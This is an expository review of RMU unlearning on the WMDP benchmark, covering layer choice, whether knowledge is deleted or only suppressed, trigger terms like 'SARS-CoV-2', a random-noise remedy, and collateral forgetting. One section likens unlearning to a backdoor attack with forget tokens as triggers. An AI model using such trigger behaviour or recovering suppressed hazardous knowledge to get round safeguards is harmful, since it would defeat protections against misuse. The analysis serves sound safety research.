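| Model | Layer | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | untreated | 64.8 | 41.1 | 60.0 |
| Yi-6B | 7 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 56.5 |
| Yi-6B | 8 | 63.3 | 39.3 | 59.9 |
| Yi-6B | 17 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 45.4 |
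| Yi-6B | 31 | 64.8 | 40.6 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | untreated | 71.2 | 43.9 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6 | 27.8 | 27.6 | 60.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10 | 65.1 | 32.5 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 17 | 35.5 | 28.0 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 31 | 70.4 | 43.4 | 62.1 |
| Mistral-7B | untreated | 67.3 | 44.1 | 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 55.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 11 | 27.6 | 25.7 | 35.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 17 | 27.4 | 27.5 | 56.7 |
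| Mistral-7B | 31 | 66.0 | 43.4 | 58.2 |

Dang and colleagues see a clear trend in favour of early layers. The failure at layer 31 fits the idea that the damage happens downstream, since almost nothing follows that layer. But results vary sharply between layers. RMU had almost no effect at layer 8 of Yi-6B, although it worked at layers 7 and 9. In Mistral-7B, layer 17 gave nearly as much forgetting as layer 7 with a smaller loss on MMLU, while using layer 11 destroyed most of the model's general knowledge. Neither the size of the target nor the number of layers after it predicts these jumps, and some of them may be chance because each layer has only one score.

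Scaling the target did not make the method more selective. Dang and colleagues used it to remove economics, law and physics from Zephyr-7B. Applied at layer 7, it reduced accuracy on all three to about chance, but also reduced accuracy on the rest of MMLU from 58.9% to 39.4%. When they replaced Wikitext with the subject-specific retain sets, the model forgot almost nothing at most layers, and at the two layers where it did forget, its MMLU score fell to about 30%. They blame the vocabulary that the forget and retain sets share.

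### Inside one treated model

In 2024 two researchers spent a few days comparing the released Zephyr RMU model with the original Zephyr-7B. They ran a handful of hazardous prompts through both and compared the activations at the last token of each prompt. The activations matched closely until the start of layer 8, which receives the output of layer 7, the layer Li and colleagues had targeted. There the RMU model's activations changed direction sharply and jumped in length.

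They concluded that, roughly, the treated model adds a large random vector to the residual stream in hazardous contexts and otherwise does nothing. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Huu-Tien and colleagues also added vectors to the activations of untreated models without changing any weights. Scores on WMDP and MMLU either both stayed level or both fell. RMU's selectivity must therefore come from the weights adjusted in training, which determine when the model adds the vector.

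The two researchers divided RMU's effect into two parts. The shallow part is the added vector, which makes the output incoherent. The deeper part is a loss of access to the knowledge, which the vector alone does not explain.

They guess that the damage goes beyond noise because of how RMU changes neurons in the MLP blocks. A neuron has input weights, which determine what activates it, and output weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream. RMU's released code changes only the output weights. A neuron that once responded to hazardous text by adding useful information might therefore still respond to it, but add part of the random vector instead. Their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive, and the whole analysis covers one model and few prompts.

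### Deletion and suppression

Researchers often describe this uncertainty as a question of deletion or suppression. In *Suppression or Deletion*, a study of image classifiers, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) define deletion as the complete removal of the relevant representations from all layers. In suppression, the representations remain in the intermediate layers and the model masks them at its output. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly distinguishes removing the influence of training data on a model's parameters from suppressing information in its outputs.

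RMU fits these definitions awkwardly because it changes activations in the middle of the model. Deletion and suppression are clearer when defined by the weights. Deletion means the weights no longer encode the knowledge, while suppression means they still encode it but the model cannot use it when processing the affected text.

Li and colleagues had some evidence for their conclusion that RMU does not just hide information superficially. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from a model's activations, on half of the WMDP questions and tested it on the other half. At every layer of the RMU-treated models, the probe did only slightly better than guessing.

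The probe shows that the treated model does not compute the answer in a form that a simple classifier can read, but not that the weights have lost the knowledge. Later layers might still encode the relevant facts but never retrieve them, because the activations they receive no longer identify the question. The probe result would then be the same as if the facts had been deleted. RMU also leaves at least 93% of Zephyr-7B's weights unchanged, which makes complete deletion unlikely. Li and colleagues wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers.

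In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) later found that much of the knowledge that current unlearning methods target remains in the weights. Huu-Tien and colleagues concede in *Beyond Forgetting* that their variants may only mask knowledge, and they call the mechanism of unlearning in language models controversial.

How much this matters for safety depends on who has access to the model. Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private and let users reach the model only through an interface. Such a company can apply unlearning just before release, even after a customer has trained the model further. Li and colleagues stated that this threat model does not cover people who have the weights and can retrain the model themselves. One of RMU's authors repeated this in reply to the 2024 inspection and welcomed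 the test against a wider range of adversaries.

The same discussion raised the question of whether RMU counts as unlearning at all or is better described as a robust form of refusal. The two researchers who had inspected the model thought that refusal works like a classifier placed in front of an intact capability, while RMU interferes with the capability itself. This would explain why the RMU model produces gibberish, when a refusing model can still write a coherent sentence about why it will not help.

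Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, would reserve "unlearning" for methods that aim to match a model retrained without a precisely specified set of data. They class RMU as "internal representation obfuscation", which makes a model unreliable on chosen inputs, and they describe WMDP as a measure of capability suppression. They are right that RMU does not meet the retraining standard, because a model that had never read the forget set would not produce gibberish when asked about it. But Li and colleagues were trying to make a model useless for certain purposes, and obfuscation may be enough for that where the weights stay private.

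### How each kind of change could harm other knowledge

The distinction also affects what side effects to expect. Deleting unwanted knowledge can damage wanted knowledge that depends on the same features. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows, in a small model whose features are known, that training the model's other outputs could weaken a shared feature even without direct pressure on that feature's own output. In a language model, weakening the features behind hazardous microbiology could damage the model's knowledge of growing yeast, and the model would then fail the yeast question however a user phrased it.

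Suppression does harm when it acts on harmless text. The model still has its knowledge of yeast, but something in the prompt causes it to add the large vector, and the later layers cannot use that knowledge. The failure would depend on wording, so a user might get a good answer to one version of the question and nonsense to another. The "SARS-CoV-2" test by Thaker and colleagues fits this pattern. Huu-Tien and colleagues also found that a single forget token in an otherwise harmless question can disrupt an unlearned model.

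The remedies also differ. A developer could reduce the harm from suppression by making the model add the vector more selectively, but would have to reteach the model any deleted material. If the guess about repurposed neurons is correct, RMU causes both kinds of harm. The added vector would disrupt the model's processing of harmless text that resembles the forget set, and the altered neurons would no longer contribute what they once did to harmless biology and computing.

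## Whether RMU reacts to specialised terms or to knowledge

RMU training disturbs a model's activations on some prompts and leaves them almost unchanged on others. The harmless questions the model gets wrong therefore depend on what triggers the disturbance. The trigger could be the prompt's vocabulary or the knowledge needed to answer it.

### Two hypotheses

According to the terminology hypothesis, forget tokens in a prompt disturb the model's activations, whatever the prompt asks. Forget tokens are specialised terms that are common in the forget set and rare in the retain set. According to the subject-matter hypothesis, the disturbance occurs whenever an answer draws on the field that the forget set covers, even if the prompt contains no forget tokens.

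Both hypotheses predict low scores on WMDP, because experts normally use a field's specialised terms when they write about it. If RMU reacts to the terms, it should lower scores on harmless questions that contain a forget token, but not on questions that cover the forget topic in plain words. If it reacts to knowledge, it should do the reverse. For example, a question about gene therapy can describe a viral vector, which is a topic in the biology part of WMDP, without naming it.

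| Question | Terminology hypothesis | Subject-matter hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The yeast question, with the name of a virus as one of the wrong answers | The model fails | The model answers normally |
| A gene therapy question about "a carrier that brings a working gene into a patient's cells" | The model answers normally | The model fails |

Both could be partly right. A model might respond weakly to a stray term and strongly when the subject fits as well.

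### Why the training text favours terminology

RMU trains a model to disturb its activations on research papers and security code, and to leave them unchanged on Wikipedia articles. The training doesn't mark which knowledge is hazardous, so the model can lower its loss by using any difference between the two sets of text.

Vocabulary is the easiest way to tell the forget text from the retain text. A few technical words are enough to identify most biomedical papers, and RMU adjusts early layers, where the model has done little of the processing needed to determine what a passage is about. Recognising the subject would probably lower the loss very little further unless the training text had many passages that discuss virology in plain words or use its terms for some other purpose.

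Many of these terms also have everyday medical uses. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a forget-set passage about the most common bacteria in urine cultures and the antibiotics that some of them resist. RMU trains the model to disturb its activations on this passage as much as on any other in the forget set.

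The forget loss also rewards a model for letting one term affect the rest of a prompt. The loss applies even to words such as "the", which are just as common in Wikipedia. The model can only use the preceding words to tell which kind of text a "the" belongs to, and an earlier technical term is a convenient clue. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes RMU as highly sensitive to keywords, with a step-like response in which the model distorts its activations on all later tokens once it detects a hazardous concept.

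Style and layout are unlikely to be the main trigger, although papers and code differ from encyclopedia articles in both. WMDP and MMLU questions have the same format, yet RMU lowers the average WMDP score far more than the average MMLU score. Dangerous content in general is not the trigger either. Li and colleagues did not try to make Zephyr-7B forget chemistry, and it scored 45.8% on WMDP's chemistry questions both before and after RMU.

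### Forget tokens in harmless questions

Huu-Tien and colleagues tested the prediction about harmless questions in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, reusing the test in which Thaker and colleagues put "SARS-CoV-2" in place of a wrong answer to an MMLU question. Their example is an anatomy question about pressure on the facial nerve, which nobody needs virology to answer. (The example prints the term as "SARS-CoV-19". No virus has that name, but it shares most of its word pieces with the real one.)

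The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly. The WMDP scores are averages over biology and cybersecurity.

| Model | Method | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with a forget token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | none | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| Zephyr-7B | Adaptive RMU | 28.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMU | 31.4 | 60.3 | 34.4 |
| Mistral-7B | RMU | 31.7 | 58.2 | 27.2 |

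The untreated Zephyr-7B again did slightly better on the altered questions. This comparison matters because, as Thaker and colleagues acknowledge, small changes to a question can disrupt any language model's answers. After RMU, the change lowered Zephyr-7B's score by 9.5 points, Llama-3-8B's by 25.9 and Mistral-7B's by 31.0, which left Mistral-7B little better than guessing. This is strong evidence that a term alone can trigger the disturbance, since the altered questions required the same knowledge as the originals.

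The size of the effect is much less certain. Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, and Huu-Tien and colleagues used the same layer, c and α for both, yet Mistral-7B lost more than three times as much as Zephyr-7B. Thaker and colleagues had measured a loss of 28 points in Zephyr-7B itself. Separate runs of RMU may produce models with different sensitivities, even when their WMDP and MMLU scores are nearly the same.

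In Huu-Tien and colleagues' version of Zephyr-7B, the term had only a partial effect, and the model kept about 70% of its above-chance accuracy on the altered questions. The term's position may partly explain this, because a language model processes text from left to right and a term cannot affect its activations on earlier words. The full effect may also require several cues.

An experiment with longer phrases supports the idea that clues add up. The wrong answers were phrases of two to sixteen words from the forget documents, selected for being closest in meaning to the whole document, as measured by a second language model. An RMU-trained Zephyr-7B scored 57.0% on ordinary MMLU questions, 52.7% with two-word phrases, 48.3% with four words, 44.6% with eight and 41.8% with sixteen.

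Two-word phrases from the forget set also did more harm when they were close in meaning to their document. So the harm depends on how strongly a phrase indicates the subject, as well as on whether it appeared in training. This fits the terminology hypothesis if "specialised" is a matter of degree, but it also makes that hypothesis harder to distinguish from the hypothesis that RMU reacts to knowledge.

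Other unlearning methods produce similar sensitivity, so RMU's loss is not its only cause. Huu-Tien and colleagues tested six versions of methods that train a model's outputs, either to make the forget text improbable or to prefer an answer such as "I don't know". All six models scored between 53% and 57% on ordinary MMLU questions, but between 24.9% and 43.2% when the questions contained the forget token. These methods do not specify how activations should change, but they used the same forget sets and Wikitext as RMU, so the contrast between the two kinds of text is a likely common cause.

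### Forget tokens as accidental triggers

Huu-Tien and colleagues compare unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger, such as an odd phrase, with a chosen behaviour. The trained model works normally until someone uses the trigger.

On this account, the forget set corresponds to the sabotaged data, forget tokens are the triggers, and the chosen behaviour is to produce activations near the target vector c·u. The retain loss acts as a defence because it trains the model to behave normally on other text. Huu-Tien and colleagues stress that the model gains no malicious ability. They add that its answers may be fluent but wrong, which is harder for a user to notice than gibberish.

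The comparison with a backdoor attack describes the failures well and explains why ordinary tests miss them, since a backdoored model also passes tests that lack the trigger. But it cannot show whether RMU reacts to specialised terms or to knowledge, because it assumes that forget tokens are the triggers. An attacker's trigger is also usually arbitrary, whereas the model has already learned a meaning for "SARS-CoV-2" and might respond to that meaning rather than to the word.

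### Training with noise

Huu-Tien and colleagues' remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, makes a small change to the retain loss. In ordinary RMU, the model must match the frozen copy's activation h₀(s) on each retain token s. With the remedy, it must match a slightly blurred version:

R = (1/m) · Σ ‖h(s) − (h₀(s) + δ)‖²

Here δ is a random vector with mean-zero entries of variance ν, drawn anew for each retain passage. It is meant to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances on harmless text, so that a single forget token no longer disrupts its output. The method needs no list of forget tokens and adds little computation.

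The table compares scores with and without the noise, again as percentages.

| Model and method | Forget-token MMLU, no noise | Forget-token MMLU, noise | WMDP, no noise | WMDP, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 47.3 | 52.3 | 28.2 | 29.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU | 43.3 | 56.6 | 28.6 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 34.4 | 47.3 | 31.4 | 34.6 |
| Mistral-7B, RMU | 27.2 | 42.2 | 31.7 | 31.7 |

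Ordinary MMLU scores changed by less than half a point. For RMU in Zephyr-7B, the noise recovered 5.0 points of the 12.5-point gap between the treated and untreated models on the altered questions. Two standard ways of making training less brittle recovered about half as much. Weight decay, which shrinks large weights, raised the score to 49.7%, and dropout, which switches off random parts of an activation during training, raised it to 49.4%.

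Weaker unlearning can't fully explain why the noise helps, because Mistral-7B gained 15 points on the altered questions with no change on WMDP. It may explain part of the benefit, since three of the four WMDP scores rose.

These results probably show the remedy at its best, because Huu-Tien and colleagues tried ten noise levels on Zephyr-7B and reported the one that performed best. With the longer phrases, the noise lowered RMU's scores by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

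It is also unclear why the noise works. Because δ averages zero, it adds only a constant to the average retain loss, so the same activations minimise the loss with or without it. Any benefit must come from the randomness it adds to individual updates.

Huu-Tien and colleagues offer a derivation instead. It assumes that a forget token shifts the activations on a harmless question by a small random amount with variance η, and that the remedy leaves random variation ν in the trained model. The probability that the token then does not raise the loss is approximately:

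P ≈ 1/2 − (1/π) · arctan( √(η/ν) / (1 + g′/g) )

Here g and g′ measure how sharply the loss responds to changes in the activation, without and with the forget token respectively. If η = ν and g = g′, the probability P that the token does no harm is about 0.35. More noise raises P, but never above one half, and the formula does not estimate how much smaller the harm becomes. In practice, too much noise lowered accuracy again.

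To check their assumption about the shift, they plotted the changes at layer 7 along the two directions of greatest variation. The changes formed a roughly bell-shaped cloud around zero. But this kind of analysis normally subtracts the average change first, which would hide the constant shift towards c·u that RMU trains the model to produce on forget text.

With the noise remedy, Adaptive RMU scored 56.6% on questions containing "SARS-CoV-2" and 56.4% on ordinary ones, so the stray term no longer measurably lowered accuracy. Yet the model still scored only 30.0% on WMDP. A model can therefore fail hazardous questions without losing accuracy when that term appears in a harmless one. The disturbance on WMDP may require several terms together, or it may depend partly on the subject.

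### Unlearning from a handful of papers

RMU can use a coreset, a small part of a training set that works about as well as the whole. This may also help show whether it reacts to specialised terms or to knowledge. Pal and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on random samples of the 600 biology papers that RMU normally uses. With all 600 papers, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.7% to 30.5%. With 30 papers (5%), it fell to 28.0% on average over five samples, and the MMLU score was within a point of the full run's. The cybersecurity scores were also close, at 26.4% for the full set and 26.7% for the 5% samples.

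The small samples needed more passes. RMU normally goes through its forget set once, but Pal and colleagues went through the 30 papers 20 times. Six papers, or 1% of the set, took more than 70 passes to reach a similar result. Thirty papers read 20 times make 600 readings, so the 30-paper run involved as much training as the full one, but with less variety. More elaborate ways of choosing the papers worked little or no better than random selection.

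Thirty papers can hardly contain all the facts needed to answer 1,273 questions, so RMU does not remove knowledge fact by fact. The model must generalise from them to the field. It could do so by recognising either the field's vocabulary or its subject matter.

Pal and colleagues favour the explanation that RMU reacts to specialised terms, and they tested it directly. They had OpenAI's o1 model pick out every word related to chemistry, biology or disease from the forget text, then ran RMU on only those words, in their original order, for 300 passes. This would reduce the passage about urine cultures to little more than a list of bacteria, infections and drugs. Training on these words still caused most, but not all, of the accuracy loss caused by training on the full text, and the treated model produced nonsense when asked to continue forget-set passages.

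This shows that RMU doesn't need sentences or the claims they contain. But a list of diseases and laboratory techniques still reveals its subject, so a model could learn to recognise either the words or the field. The list also falls short of full text, which suggests that the other words contribute something.

Another of their measurements is evidence against a simple version of the terminology hypothesis. A 5% sample contained only about 14% of the different keywords in the full set, yet the model did as badly on WMDP after training on that sample as after full training. If it had learned to respond only to particular words, it should have kept more of its accuracy on questions that used different ones. Pal and colleagues emphasise that 14% is well above 5%, and suggest that this helps to explain why small samples work.

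The simple version could still hold if the 14% includes the most common terms and nearly every WMDP question contains some of them. Pal and colleagues also suggest that the papers in the forget set closely resemble one another. If so, a few papers could represent the rest under either hypothesis.

### The withheld questions

RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score about as much on Li and colleagues' 122 withheld biology questions as on the public ones. This is the most direct support for the subject-matter hypothesis, because it suggests that unlearning extends to related knowledge that the public test does not cover.

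However, shared vocabulary could explain this equally well. Both sets came from the same writing process, so they presumably name many of the same organisms and techniques. A model that responded only to those names would fail both sets. The sample is also too small to reveal a modest difference between the two sets, because a score near 30% on 122 questions has a margin of error of about eight points.

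Li and colleagues' measurements on Yi-34B have a similar problem. The model's activations stayed close to normal on general biology papers, but Li and colleagues had used keywords to exclude papers on sensitive topics from that set. The result would therefore be expected whether the model reacts to hazardous subject matter or only to its terminology.

Cybersecurity might provide a better test. About 880 of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions require a model to examine assembly code, functions or network packets, where technical words may be scarce. If RMU lowered accuracy on these, a reaction to specialised terms would be a less convincing explanation. The overall score can't show whether it did, because the untreated Zephyr-7B scored only 44.0%. It would get that score if it guessed on all the code and packet questions and answered 59% of the others correctly, and RMU could not then have lowered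 its accuracy on the code. Even if accuracy on the code did fall, the model could have learned to respond to patterns in code, because the forget set also contains it.

### Hard cases

Suppose a school pupil asks whether the influenza virus carries its genes as DNA or RNA. The question is elementary, but it names a virus that is likely to appear often in the forget set. The terminology hypothesis therefore predicts that the model will struggle. The subject-matter hypothesis predicts a normal answer if the model has learned to recognise expert work with dangerous viruses, but a failure if it has learned to recognise virology as a whole.

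Li and colleagues reported that RMU reduced performance on introductory virology questions. This is evidence against the narrow version of the subject-matter hypothesis, the one a developer would hope for. It does not distinguish the broad version from the terminology hypothesis, because introductory virology questions usually name a virus.

In Llama-3-8B, the noise remedy raised accuracy on MMLU's college biology questions from 34.7% after ordinary RMU to 60.4%, while the WMDP score rose by only 3.2 points. Much of the harm to college biology was therefore avoidable without giving up most of the forgetting. This suggests that RMU does not have to suppress all of biology to work, and that the ordinary version may respond too readily to words that college biology shares with the forget set.

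The evidence fits a position between the two hypotheses, in which the model responds to what words mean, whether or not the question depends on them. At the layers that RMU adjusts, a model's activation for "SARS-CoV-2" probably already encodes some information about the term, such as that it is a virus and causes disease. If training tied the disturbance to such features, a single term could trigger it in an anatomy question, and so could related terms that were absent from training. Phrases closer to the unlearned subject would do more harm, as Huu-Tien and colleagues found.

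The experiments with forget tokens add specialised terms to harmless questions but don't remove them from questions on the forget topic, so they leave open how RMU affects plainly worded questions on that topic. A fair test would put the same question in technical and in plain language, and would include the untreated model because the plain version might be harder for any model to understand. Harmless topics such as gene therapy would be enough. If the treated model failed both versions, it would have to be recognising the subject without its usual terms. If it failed only the technical version, its low WMDP score would partly reflect the questions' technical wording.

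## What RMU removes from closely related subjects

RMU damages knowledge of some harmless subjects much more than others. In Zephyr-7B, it lowered accuracy on introductory virology from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of random guessing, but accuracy on college biology fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%. Both drops are examples of collateral forgetting, the unintended loss of knowledge.

The size of the loss depends largely on how close a subject is to the target. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, sort test material into the forget set itself, other text on the same topic, and text on different topics. For RMU, a similar scheme has these groups:

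- The target is the knowledge that the forget set represents. WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions test it.
- Adjacent subjects share facts, methods or vocabulary with the target. Introductory virology and computer security are the closest, and general biology and computer science are a little further away.
- Distant subjects, such as history, share little with the target beyond ordinary language.

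*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) defines collateral forgetting more strictly, counting lost knowledge only if a model retrained without the forget set would have kept it. Li and colleagues had no retrained model, so their scores measure only how much each subject lost in total.

### Scores on four neighbouring subjects

Li and colleagues reported separate scores for the four MMLU subjects closest to the target and for WMDP's chemistry questions. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly before and after RMU.

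| Subject | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after | Mixtral-8x7B before | Mixtral-8x7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 57.2 | 22.3 | 50.0 | 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 | 58.0 |
| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 82.6 | 81.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 | 63.0 | 57.0 | 64.0 | 67.0 |
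| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 | 45.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 55.2 | 54.7 |

RMU reduced accuracy most in virology, where it removed 97% of Zephyr-7B's above-chance accuracy, all of Yi-34B's and 63% of Mixtral's. In computer security, it removed 50%, 64% and 40%, respectively. MMLU has only 166 questions on virology and 100 on computer security, but these losses are too large to be due to chance. Zephyr-7B answered 44 fewer virology questions and 20 fewer security questions correctly.

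The changes in the two college subjects are much smaller. In college biology, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B each answered 7 fewer of the 144 questions correctly, and Mixtral answered 2 fewer. A single change of that size could be noise, but all three scores fell, so a slight loss is likely. In college computer science, Zephyr-7B answered one fewer of the 100 questions correctly, Yi-34B answered six fewer and Mixtral answered three more, which is too inconsistent to show an effect.

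The virology scores may understate the damage because Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B already score at chance level, and a multiple-choice score cannot fall much lower. The test's many faulty virology questions also make the exact losses uncertain.

Larger or more knowledgeable models did not consistently lose less in the adjacent subjects. Yi-34B had the best security score before RMU and lost the most, ending within a point of Zephyr-7B's score. Mixtral kept more of both adjacent subjects, but it also kept slightly more of the target. RMU removed 82% of Mixtral's above-chance accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and 84% of Zephyr-7B's, so weaker unlearning explains little of Mixtral's advantage in virology. The models also had different settings for c and α, and three models are too few to separate the possible causes.

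The three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B spread their damage over the whole field, rather than concentrating it close to the target as RMU does. They left virology scores of 37% to 40% and security scores of 52% to 62%, all higher than RMU's, but lowered college biology to between 47% and 54%, compared with 63% under RMU. They also removed much less of the target knowledge.

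Even so, Huu-Tien and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B showed that RMU does not always spare college biology. How far the damage extends into related subjects can evidently differ between models or training runs.

### Chemistry as an untargeted check

The chemistry questions are a useful check because they differ from the target questions only in subject, and Li and colleagues did not train the models to forget chemistry. If RMU harmed performance on expert scientific questions in general, the chemistry scores should have fallen too.

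RMU barely changed scores on the 408 chemistry questions in the WMDP benchmark. Zephyr-7B's score stayed the same, Mixtral's fell by half a point, and Yi-34B's fell by 3.2 points, or about 13 questions. Older unlearning methods lowered Zephyr-7B's score by 4 to 12 points. These larger drops show that the questions can detect collateral damage, and RMU caused little of it in chemistry.

Chemistry is somewhat related to the target, because the biology part of WMDP touches on toxins and other poisons. The stable chemistry scores suggest that the severe damage stops somewhere between virology and chemistry, but they come from questions where the model only has to choose a letter. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) included WMDP's chemistry questions in tests of an RMU-treated Zephyr-7B and found that conclusions about unlearning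 methods changed with the way the models had to answer.

### Removing law, physics and economics

RMU can also damage closely related subjects when the subject being removed has nothing to do with weapons. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues used it to remove physics, law or economics from Zephyr-7B. They chose these subjects because each seemed fairly separate from the rest of MMLU, and built the forget sets from freely licensed textbooks ranging from high-school to graduate level. For each subject removed, they also tested a related one that the model was supposed to keep.

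| Subject removed | Before | After | Subject to keep | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 | 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 | 29.2 |
| Law | 56.7 | 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 | 37.0 |
| Economics | 60.2 | 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 | 41.2 |

RMU was supposed to remove the model's knowledge of law and preserve its knowledge of jurisprudence, the theory of law. The model lost 91% of its above-chance accuracy on law, but it also lost 74% on jurisprudence. Its overall MMLU score fell by only 4.1 points.

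Accuracy fell much less in econometrics, with five fewer correct answers out of 114. This is probably because econometrics applies statistics to economic data, so it shares less vocabulary with introductory economics than jurisprudence shares with the rest of law. But this explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, and nobody measured the overlap.

The mathematics score fell by 5.4 points after RMU, a change Li and colleagues describe as small. But the untreated model scored only 9.6 points above chance, so it lost more than half of that margin. With 370 questions and such a low starting score, the result can't rule out damage to mathematics or establish its size.

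### A finer scale of distance

MMLU has only a few subjects close to the target, so it can't show how the loss changes between virology and, say, history. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) built a test to measure this change in *RippleBench*. They had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 name the topic of each WMDP biology question, which gave 584 topics. For each topic, a search program ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to it in meaning. Claude then extracted facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them, for a total of 352,961.

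The ten articles closest to the topic "influenza B virus" include one on influenza A. Rhinovirus, a cause of the common cold, appears between ranks 50 and 100, and herd immunity appears between 250 and 500. Most articles beyond rank 500 are unrelated, such as lists of films.

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight versions of Llama-3-8B, each of which another group had treated with a different unlearning method, including RMU. The untreated model was accurate at all distances from the unlearned topics. All eight treated versions did worst close to those topics, and nearly all of them recovered as distance increased. RMU's pattern of losses was almost the same in Zephyr-7B, so it doesn't seem specific to one model.

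The model's accuracy also fell steadily during RMU training, over eight successive versions, whereas another method, Erasure of Language Memory, caused a sharp early drop and then a partial recovery. How much related knowledge the model keeps therefore depends partly on when the developer stops training.

Rinberg and colleagues also report that every method caused some loss on topics far from the target. Their results probably exaggerate this loss, because they measured distance from one topic at a time, while the treated models had unlearned the whole field at once. An article on rhinovirus, for example, might be far from anthrax but close to influenza, and the test would count its questions at both distances. On average, each question appears at nearly eight different distances, so some of the apparent damage to distant topics may be damage to topics close to another target.

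The correct answers are also unevenly distributed, with C correct for 44% of the questions and D for only 8%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this does not affect comparisons, because the treated and untreated models are tested on the same questions. But if RMU makes a model choose the same letter regardless of the question, its score could be anywhere from 8% to 44%, depending on the letter. The general shape of the curve is therefore more reliable than the exact loss at any one point.

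Exact ranks also deserve little weight. People agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time when they compared one of the ten closest topics with a distant one, but only at chance level when both topics were distant. The ranking fails to distinguish different meanings of a word, so the neighbours of Agent Orange, a herbicide used in war, include the colour orange.

After unlearning, models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on new questions written from the most closely related Wikipedia articles. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts, and suggest that a model may have unlearned only the exact questions used in training. RMU as Li and colleagues designed it can't have done this, because it trains on research papers rather than the questions. The gap may instead arise because the WMDP questions contain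 more specialised terms, which would disturb the model's activations more strongly. Questions written from encyclopedia articles may also be easier to answer from general knowledge.

If the gap is real, RMU removes harmless knowledge from closely related subjects and still leaves the model able to answer some questions on the target topics.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, also generated questions near the unlearned content and further from it. In the worst case, an unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of their questions, though the original model could answer them. They were searching for weak spots, so this result shows that large gaps can exist, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

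### Closeness inside the model

Two texts can also be close in the sense that a model represents them with similar activations. Dolgova and Stich show mathematically why this kind of closeness should matter. In their simplest case, a linear model has to forget a single training example. It does so by gradient ascent, which adjusts the model to make its error on that example larger. The extra error on another example, compared with retraining, is approximately:

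extra error ≈ k · ⟨q, f⟩²

Here f is the vector for the forgotten example and q is the vector for the other one. The angle brackets mean the dot product, which equals cosine similarity for vectors of length 1. The factor k depends on the noise in the data, the length of training and the forgotten example, but not on q. The extra error is therefore nine times as large for an example with a similarity of 0.9 to the forgotten one as for an example with a similarity of 0.3, and it is almost zero for an example whose vector is at right angles to f.

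A linear model uses the same weights for every example. Raising the error on f means moving the weights along the direction of f, which changes the prediction for any example that has a component in that direction.

Dolgova and Stich also analysed a method that gives the forget set random labels while continuing to train on a retain set of text or images to keep. In their idealised model, this can restore correct predictions on the retain set, but predictions on new examples that resemble the forget set can still be wrong. RMU's retain loss has the same limit, since it uses only Wikipedia articles.

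The pattern also held in image classifiers. After a model unlearned the handwritten digit 9, it lost the most accuracy, compared with a retrained model, on the digits whose representations were closest to those of a 9.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Should LLMs Forget* that language models' answers changed most on retain examples whose representations were closest to the forget set. When they used negative preference optimisation, which trains a model to avoid its old answers, on Llama-3-8B, its score fell from 76.9 to 31.5 on the target facts and from 87.6 to 72.1 on neighbouring facts. Its MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 62.8%.

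Su and colleagues used gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the damage decreased more gradually as questions became less related to the unlearned text. They divided Wikipedia passages into ten topics and made the model unlearn 50 passages at a time. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on questions about the unlearned passages, 3.6 points on other passages about the same topic, and 2.9 points on different topics. The model therefore lost nearly as much accuracy on different topics as on other passages about the same topic. Gradient ascent has no retain loss to protect other knowledge, which may explain why the damage spread so far.

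Much of the damage was also predictable without running the unlearning. Measurements of how the forget text related to the test text predicted the damage better than measurements of either text alone. On a topic it had not seen, the best predictor accounted for 71% of the variation in damage from gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B.

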